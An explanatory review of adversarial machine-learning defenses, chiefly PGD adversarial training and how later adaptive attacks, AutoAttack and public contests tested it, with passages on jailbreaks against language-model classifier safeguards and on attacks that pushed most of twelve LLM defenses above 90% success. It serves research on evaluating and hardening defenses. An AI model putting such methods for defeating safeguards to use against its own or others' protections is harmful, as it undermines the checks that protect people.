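# Defenses that survived adaptive attack, from adversarial training to classifier safeguards

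## What does it mean for a defense to survive an adaptive attack?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a network that labeled 99.2% of images of handwritten digits correctly. They then changed the pixels by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in whichever direction raised the network's error. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, worse than random guessing among ten digits, although a person can still read the altered images. A jailbreak is a related attack on language models, in which a prompt gets past the model's safeguards, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction.

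Researchers have proposed many defenses, and most did not last. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose one. Adversarial training is one of the few defenses that have done better. A developer trains an image classifier on adversarial examples generated against it during training, and the method's main claims have largely held since 2017. Developers also protect language models with classifier safeguards, which read prompts and answers and block harmful exchanges. Whether either defense survived depends a good deal on what its developers claimed and what the attackers were allowed to do.

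### Threat models and measures

A threat model states the limits within which a defense claims to hold, including what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini and colleagues count it as part of the defense itself, because without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Mądry and colleagues give an example of a claim that is easy to refute. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.7 of the brightness range. Any attacker allowed to change pixels by more than half that range can turn every picture into a uniform gray rectangle, which no classifier can label correctly, so the reported accuracy must have come from testing with a weak attack.

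For images the most common restriction is the l-infinity limit. The researcher picks a small number ε (epsilon), and no pixel may change by more than ε. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and i runs over the pixel values, the condition is

max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

The attacker may change every pixel, provided that each change is no larger than ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a common choice of ε is 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit doesn't describe real attackers well, since they might simply rotate a picture. They still defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. If a paper claims robustness only within a given ε, a successful attack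 with larger changes may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim.

Whether a defense survives also depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each small change to the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a full set of scores or just the final answer. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the same seven-step attack left 50.0% accuracy when the attacker worked on the network directly and 64.2% when the attacker had to prepare the images on a separately trained copy. Researchers generally ask for white-box tests, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design. A defense that holds against white-box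 attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the threat model. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the test images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but its robust accuracy is 0%. Evaluations of language models mostly use attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked inputs, that achieve the attacker's goal.

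Text has no obvious counterpart to ε. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, so the threat model needs another limit, often one based on the attacker's goal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safeguards built at the AI company Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert who wants to carry out a dangerous process needs many correct answers and cannot check them, and so gains little from a trick that works once. A single harmful answer therefore does not refute the claim that a defense stops universal jailbreaks, and they report that their testers did extract some harmful information.

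### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of old attacks against a new defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defense to design an attack, then adjusts it until it works or the budget runs out. Results from the two can differ widely because the old attacks were tuned against other models, and a new defense may stop them only by breaking an assumption they relied on.

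The k-winners-take-all defense shows how a network can appear robust when it isn't. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain the mechanism in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Each layer of the network passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are among the k largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradients are useless to an attacker. Researchers call this gradient masking, because adversarial examples still exist but the usual way of finding them no longer works. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on such a network. One gradient-based attack never succeeded, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as with no attack, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have reported a perfect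 defense. Another attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they picked. Defenders had often taken an "adaptive" attack from a paper on an earlier defense and run it unchanged, which is close to static testing. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defense needs its own. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that static testing became common again when the field moved on to language models.

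Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender must show that there is none. One working attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove. A failed attack is often poor evidence anyway, because the person running it may have set it up badly. Random testing is also weak evidence, because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately search for. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

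An image classifier's true robust accuracy at a given ε is a definite number, but computing it exactly is usually infeasible. Each attack gives an upper bound on it, and later attacks can only lower the best known bound or leave it unchanged.

Certified defenses prove a lower bound on accuracy under attack. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the underlying classifier picks most often (*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2020). A small change to the image can shift the probability of each class only a little, so a class with a clear lead keeps it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for the l2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified 49% accuracy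 for changes with an l2 norm below 0.5. This limit is small, since changing one color value of one pixel by half its range reaches it. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, and Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs generally cover only the specific images checked. If the proof is sound, an attack can succeed only outside the certified limit, and this applies to the attack on certified defenses listed in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). The question of survival therefore arises mainly for defenses without proofs. These were the stronger ones in practice in 2020, when Croce and Hein wrote that certified methods could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations.

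### Three things that "survived" can mean

In one sense, a defense survives if its published accuracy stays roughly right under later attacks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues claimed that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy at an ε of 8, which they called "still far from satisfactory". Three years later Croce and Hein tested the released network with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. They list the network's reported accuracy as 47.04%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 44.04%. Strictly, that three-point drop refutes the reported figure, but anyone who had relied on the 2017 paper would still have had about the right idea of how robust the network was.

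In the same retest, by contrast, AutoAttack cut the robust accuracy of a handwritten-digit network by Taghanaki and colleagues from a reported 64.25% to 0.00%. Under the same limit of 0.3, the digit network of Mądry and colleagues went from 89.62% to 88.50%. Claims of near-total protection have failed as well. Most of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked had reported attack success rates near zero, and for most of the twelve the new rate was above 90%. Lower claims can fail too. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, also came with a claim of 46% on CIFAR-10 at practically the same ε, and Athalye and colleagues cut it to 9%.

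The 44% may be too high. AutoAttack is a fixed package of attacks that Croce and Hein offer as a minimal test for new defenses, so an attack built by hand for one network might reduce its accuracy further. The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for this by showing each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure from any evaluation, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Even if the 44% holds, the protection is poor. The network classifies 87.14% of the images correctly without an attack, so the attacker still turns about half of its right answers into wrong ones.

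"Survived" can also mean that an attacker can beat the defense, but the defense still makes the attack harder. Researchers who work on image classifiers tend to give no credit for this. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, the second defense is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues argue similarly that a language model defense that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours offers nothing like the security of cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. The argument is sound for an attacker who can rent the cluster and needs to succeed only once. It has less force for the attacker Sharma and colleagues have in mind, an amateur who needs dozens of reliable answers and has to find a new way around the safeguard for many of them. The difficulty then includes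 the skill and time an attack takes and the risk of getting caught, which are much harder to measure than computing time.

In the strongest sense, a defense survives if nobody has beaten it. A defense that no capable person has examined also meets this standard, so the claim is informative only with a record of who tried, with what access and for how long, and it holds only until someone succeeds. Neither adversarial training nor the classifier safeguards meet this standard in every case. Adversarial training has survived mostly in the sense that its published numbers stayed roughly right, and the classifier safeguards mostly in the sense that they make an attacker's work harder.

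## How does adversarial training with projected gradient descent work, and what did its authors claim?

An image classifier learns by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct answer a low probability. L(θ, x, y) is the loss on an image x with correct label y, where θ (theta) stands for all the network's adjustable parameters. In ordinary training, the developer looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over the training images. That average doesn't include altered copies of the images, so it can be close to zero even when the network misclassifies a slightly altered copy of nearly every image.

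Mądry and colleagues put them in. An attacker first alters each image as harmfully as the threat model allows, and training then lowers the loss on the altered version. In symbols, the developer solves

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here δ (delta) is the change to the image, S is the set of allowed changes (no pixel value may move by more than ε), and E is the average over images and their labels. The formula's inner problem is to attack a fixed network by finding the allowed change that raises its loss most. The outer problem is to train a robust network by finding parameters for which even that worst loss is low. Mądry and colleagues call ρ(θ) the adversarial loss.

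If the adversarial loss is close to zero, no allowed change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses. This is the basis for the guarantees discussed in the paper. But computing the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible, so the developer has to approximate it with a practical attack, and the guarantee depends on how close that attack comes to the true maximum.

Both the formula and the idea of training on adversarial examples predate 2017. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939, and they credit three papers from 2015 with applying the form to adversarial examples. Those papers used weak, mostly single-step attacks. The earliest versions of adversarial training also mixed altered images with clean ones, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Mądry and colleagues added a much stronger attack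 to the training loop and ran experiments meant to show that this attack comes close to solving the inner problem.

### From one step to many

The standard one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the image. In a real network, the gradient changes as the pixels move, so a direction that raised the loss at the start may no longer do so after a step of ε.

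Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, of size α (alpha), and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Proj is the projection, which takes any pixel value that has moved further than ε from the original and sets it back to the nearest allowed value. The attacker raises the loss, but the method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Mądry and colleagues start each run from a random point within ε of the original image.

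An example with only two pixel values shows the mechanics. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 and answers "positive" whenever the score is above zero. The image x = (0.5, 0.2) belongs to the positive class. Its score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the classifier is right. The attacker wants to push the score down, which means lowering x₁ and raising x₂. With steps of 0.05, starting from the image itself to keep things simple, PGD goes through these points:

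| Step | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | −0.05 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.40) | −0.20 |

If ε is 0.1, the attack gets no further than the second step. A third step would put each value 0.15 away from its original, so the projection returns them to (0.40, 0.30), where the score is still 0.1 and the answer is still correct. If ε is 0.2, the attacker can take the fourth step, which flips the class.

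For a linear score like this one, a formula gives the worst case directly. Each unit of ε can lower the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1 = 3, so the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.4 − 3ε. The class flips once ε exceeds about 0.133. FGSM would find the same worst case in a single step. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proves a formula of this kind for linear classifiers in general, in which the worst-case loss is the loss after the score is reduced by the attacker's limit times the size of the weights. Deep networks have no such formula, so the developer has to search for the worst case.

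### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The developer takes a small batch of images and moves each to a random point within the limit. The developer then runs k steps of PGD to raise the loss on each image, holding the network's parameters fixed. Next, the developer computes the loss on the altered images, using their original correct labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. PGD attacks the next batch using the updated parameters.

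In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the altered image is (0.4, 0.3), and training treats it as an ordinary positive example. The attack has raised the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), from 0.51 to 0.64. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.19, −0.86) and the constant from −0.4 to about 0.08. The worst score within the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.69. About four fifths of that rise comes from the constant, which also makes the classifier more likely to label images of the other class "positive". Training on altered images of that class lowers the constant again.

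For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used an ε of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, with 7 steps of 2. The steps total 0.4 and 14, both more than ε, so a pixel can move from its original value to the limit. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start every time it appears in training.

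PGD makes training much slower. An ordinary update needs one forward pass through the network, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step needs another pair, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long, or 8 times for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times for MNIST. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treat this factor as a minimum, because the harder problem may also need more rounds through the training data. Once trained, the network takes no more computation to run than any other of its size. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that the search for δ accounts for all the extra computation per update. Variants of the method that need less computation save it mainly in this search.

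### Is the update mathematically sound?

The parameter update treats the altered image as fixed, even though the worst change depends on the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined as a maximum. If the loss is smooth and only one change is worst, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss with that change held fixed.

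Real networks violate the theorem's conditions. Their loss has corners because common components such as the ReLU (a unit that sets negative values to zero) are not smooth. PGD may also stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but perhaps not the highest overall. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that training will practically never land exactly on a corner, and that lowering the loss at a local maximum still fixes a real weakness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is more cautious and calls adversarial training a heuristic that has generally worked well in practice.

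The 2017 paper also contains an error. It derives a corollary from the theorem that the gradient at any worst-case change gives a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. If two changes to an image are equally harmful and the developer updates the network against only one of them, the update may raise the loss on the other, and so raise the maximum. A smaller learning rate doesn't help. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example when the inner problem has several solutions.

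Latorre and colleagues propose an update that corrects this. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training, and the training was more stable. But they acknowledge that plain PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a common way of rescaling values inside a network, and that current theory cannot explain why. The flawed corollary has therefore had little practical effect, and the case for PGD training depends on experiments.

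### The restart experiment and the conjecture drawn from it

The most important of these experiments concerns the inner problem. A deep network's loss, as a function of the image, has many peaks, so a method that climbs from one starting point could easily end on a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the problem was intractable and settled for one-step approximations.

Mądry and colleagues tested this by taking five images from the MNIST test set and five from CIFAR-10, starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and letting every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image, the final loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers. The runs had reached different peaks, since their end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit would be, and the loss dipped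 along the straight line between any two of them. These results suggest that the loss has many peaks of similar height, so it hardly matters which one an attack reaches.

From this they conjectured that first-order attackers, who use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand every first-order attack, including those not yet invented. They compared this to cryptography, which also assumes that attackers have limited computation. They considered it natural to restrict attackers to gradients because researchers use gradients to solve nearly all large optimization problems in machine learning.

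They also acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. It shows only that gradient methods do not find such points easily. Even 100,000 random starts can miss them if they are rare enough, and an attacker who searches without gradients might find one. They respond that attackers who see only the network's outputs can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input, and so are still using first-order methods. Some of these attackers do, but others use random search and never estimate a gradient.

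The paper's own results also show that similar losses can come with different accuracy. On the MNIST network, one run of 40 PGD steps left 93.2% accuracy, while 100 steps with 20 restarts left 89.3%, although the attack method was the same and the loss peaks supposedly had nearly the same height. An image near the border between two classes probably needs only a slightly higher loss to be misclassified, and one successful restart out of 20 is enough to count it as an error.

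As further support, Mądry and colleagues point out that their networks also resisted attacks other than the one used in training, but these attacks were less varied than they look. For the best-known alternative, by Carlini and Wagner, they used its loss function but optimized it with PGD. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than under the strongest plain PGD attack on each. The other attacks were FGSM, PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class, and images prepared on other networks with these same methods. All of these attacks follow gradients, so the results fit the conjecture but provide little evidence about attackers outside it.

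### Stronger attacks in training and larger networks

Training against a weak attack can be useless. Mądry and colleagues trained a "simple" network and a "wide" one, with layers ten times as wide, on CIFAR-10, using ordinary, FGSM or PGD images. The table gives the share of test images each network classified correctly at an ε of 8.

| Network | Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
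| Simple | ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks resist FGSM very well but have no resistance to PGD. They even classify FGSM-altered images more accurately than clean ones, because FGSM generates a very restricted set of altered images and the network learns to recognize that set. This fault is known as label leaking. When ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, FGSM finds much the same images as PGD, and the problem mostly disappears.

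Robustness also depends on the size of the network. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its boundary, but a robust one has to do this for the entire box of allowed changes around each image, which usually takes a more complicated boundary. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size, up to sixteen times the original. Small networks that could learn the digits well in ordinary training assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, moving from the simple to the wide network cut the training loss on PGD images from 1.11 to 0.0218.

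The benefit on new images was much smaller. Accuracy under the 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose by about eight points. The wide network classified 100% of its training images correctly under PGD attack, which Mądry and colleagues rightly take as proof that the optimization works. But the same network failed on more than half of the test images under attack, so the security provided by a near-zero adversarial loss on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

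The digits were far easier to defend, and the first layer of the trained MNIST network suggests why. The network used only three of that layer's 32 filters, and each of those had become a simple threshold that ignores pixel values below a certain level. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 still tells them apart. This doesn't work for color photographs, which are full of intermediate values. But thresholds can't fully explain the robustness on digits, because when Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

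### What the paper claimed

Mądry and colleagues made narrow numerical claims. Against the strongest white-box attacks they had tried, they claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8 and more than 89% on MNIST at an ε of 0.3. Against black-box attackers, who had to prepare their images on a different network, they claimed more than 95% on MNIST and more than 64% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images slightly for MNIST, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and more for CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

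The MNIST figure was tested more thoroughly than the CIFAR-10 figure. It comes from an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, while the CIFAR-10 figure comes from a 20-step attack, and the paper reports only that other settings made no significant difference. Going from 7 steps to 20 had already lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 4.2 points, so a reader in 2017 had some reason to expect that an attack with more steps would lower it a little further.

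The paper makes stronger claims elsewhere. The introduction says that the findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach", and a later passage describes a path towards models with "guaranteed robustness". The preprint's abstract describes a security guarantee against "any adversary", while the version that Mądry and colleagues published at a 2018 conference says "a well-defined class of adversaries". The second wording fits the evidence better, but even that narrower guarantee depends on the conjecture about first-order attackers and on a low adversarial loss for images the network has never seen. On CIFAR-10, the loss on such images was clearly not low.

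The authors acknowledged this, and said only that they believed further work would produce robust networks for such photographs. They also released their code and invited attacks on both networks in two public contests, the *MNIST Challenge* and the *CIFAR10 Challenge*, so that other researchers could check the numbers.

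## What happened when other researchers attacked adversarially trained models?

Adversarial training produces an ordinary network, with no filter, detector or source of randomness for an attacker to work around. The attacker can choose which loss to raise, how many steps to take and how large, and where to start the search, but can adapt little else. Between 2018 and 2021 researchers tried all of these, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about three points of accuracy, while many of the other defenses they attacked lost thirty or more.

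### Nine defenses from one conference

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues re-examined the defenses in papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They set aside two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, then attacked the other nine within the limits each defense's developers had set. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

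The table shows how much accuracy remained. A limit of 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale is nearly the same as an ε of 8 on a 0-to-255 scale.

| Defense | Images | Limit | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | shattered | 0% |
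| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | stochastic | 0% |
| Randomization layer | ImageNet | 0.031 | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | none | 15% |

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because part of the defense changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, and a slightly larger one flips a whole digit, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient.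 This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it for many steps still produces adversarial examples. The encoding's developers had measured 50% accuracy for the encoding by itself, and this attack reduced it to 0%.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. The randomization layer resizes and pads each image at random before the network classifies it, so a gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

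Gradients vanish or explode when a defense puts the image through a very long computation. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model, which has learned what normal images look like, to replace a suspicious image with a similar but more plausible one. PixelDefend's output closely resembles its input, so the attackers ignored the replacement step when computing gradients, and this was enough to break the defense.

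Defense-GAN is the one defense they broke only partly. They found adversarial images that its generative model could have produced, which a perfect clean-up step would leave unchanged. But the real clean-up step is imperfect and altered them, and a second attack succeeded on only 45% of the images. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy therefore comes from the imperfection of its clean-up step.

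The two defenses without obfuscated gradients kept nearly all the accuracy their developers had claimed. One of them, cascade adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples made in advance against another network, along with examples from fast single-step attacks. Its developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed 16% accuracy at about half the usual ε. Athalye and colleagues reduced this only to 15%. The defense was still weak, since a network trained with PGD keeps over 70% at the same ε.

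### Warning signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking often leaves traces in a defense's published results. Athalye and colleagues list five such traces, each of which should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. This usually means that the longer attack has got stuck at a local maximum.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
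- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points within the limit, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack much more successful.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second of these. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images generated on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues found another case in a defense based on error-correcting codes. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ε of half the brightness range, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every picture into the same gray rectangle.

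Adversarial training with PGD showed no such signs of obfuscated gradients on CIFAR-10. In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, PGD attacks did more damage than one-step FGSM attacks, and white-box attacks did more than black-box ones. Athalye and colleagues believed that the method does not obfuscate gradients because their own gradient-based attacks succeeded on some of the images and because Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests on the list.

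Neither reason is conclusive. The second relies on the defenders' own work, and Athalye and colleagues admit that the list may not cover every case of masking. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke a detector whose paper had shown none of the usual warning signs. Better evidence on adversarial training came from attackers who used other loss functions, other starting points or no gradients.

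### Two public contests

Mądry and colleagues ran their MNIST and CIFAR-10 contests in the same way. They published the training code and the network's design but kept the trained weights secret, so entrants had to prepare their images on other networks. They also published a SHA-256 digest of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Once they released the weights, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that they had not swapped in a stronger network after seeing the attacks. Each entry contained altered versions of all 10,000 test images, which the organizers ran through the secret network.

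The 2017 paper's claim of more than 95% accuracy against black-box attacks on MNIST did not quite hold. The strongest of the organizers' opening entries left accuracy at 96.08%, but within about a week Florian Tramèr had lowered it to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. By late September, another entrant had reached 92.76% using a neural network that generates adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest black-box accuracy when that part of the contest closed was 63.39%, from one of the organizers' opening entries.

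The organizers then released the weights, in October 2017 for MNIST and December 2017 for CIFAR-10, and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks. The strongest initial attack on MNIST was PGD with 100 steps and 50 random restarts, which reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. Over almost four years, nine entrants added a dozen more attacks to the MNIST leaderboard. The last, in August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%, a further drop of 162 images out of 10,000.

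On CIFAR-10, the organizers' best attack was a single run of 20-step PGD, which left the network with 47.04% accuracy. In August 2018, Tianhang Zheng lowered accuracy to 45.21% by running the same attack with ten random restarts, and an attack of a different design lowered it to 44.71%. More than three quarters of his improvement came from repeating the organizers' attack, so the lighter testing of the CIFAR-10 network explains part of its larger drop.

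The leaderboards are useful evidence but hard to interpret, because the organizers promised a place only to attacks that beat all the earlier ones. The boards therefore recorded few failures and don't show how many people tried or how hard. The 63.39% on CIFAR-10 could mean that many capable attackers failed to do better, or that hardly anyone took part. The MNIST white-box leaderboard is stronger evidence because many separate attempts ended up within a percentage point of each other.

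### Other starting points

Tashiro, Song and Ermon argued in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that PGD's random starting points are less varied than they look. Adversarial training teaches a network to give similar outputs for all images within the perturbation limit, so restarts from different pixel values often begin with nearly the same class scores and end at similar points.

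They proposed choosing a random direction in the space of class scores instead. Before each run, the attacker takes two large steps that push the network's scores in that direction, then starts PGD from there. On a network they had adversarially trained themselves, the average distance between the class scores at the starting points rose from 0.376 to 6.406.

Tashiro and colleagues tried this on the released networks from the two contests, with 20 restarts each. The new starting points lowered accuracy from 46.03% to 44.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.31% to 90.06% on MNIST. They also attacked six more recent defenses on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8. Compared with ordinary restarts, accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 4.5 points for five of them. For the sixth, feature scattering, it fell from 56.49% to 39.52%.

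This result weakens the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues, because if random pixels lead to similar class scores, its 100,000 starts per image were less varied than they appear. Still, the better starting points lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than two points, so the original experiment missed little.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein identified two further weaknesses in ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, since steps that are too large jump over good points and steps that are too small never reach them. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

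The other weakness is the standard loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 20, 0 and −5, and the first is correct. The probability of the second class is then about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability drops to about e⁻²⁰⁰. This is too small for the number format networks normally use, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient also becomes zero, and PGD stops moving even if an adversarial example is close by.

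Croce and Hein replaced this loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw class scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the loss is −(20 − 0)/(20 + 5) = −0.8. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the loss stays at −0.8 and a network's overconfidence can't make its gradients vanish. The loss becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image.

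AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a version of the DLR loss that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. Square Attack uses random search and needs only the network's output scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack package on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks without a random component. The exception was a network whose developers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

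The drops fall into two groups. Of the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8, 16 lost less than 6 points and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. The median drop was 4.0 points, and the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0. The small drops probably reflect ordinary gaps in testing, such as too few restarts, while the large ones suggest that the original attack hadn't been working.

The individual attacks show the difference. The table gives the accuracy each one left.

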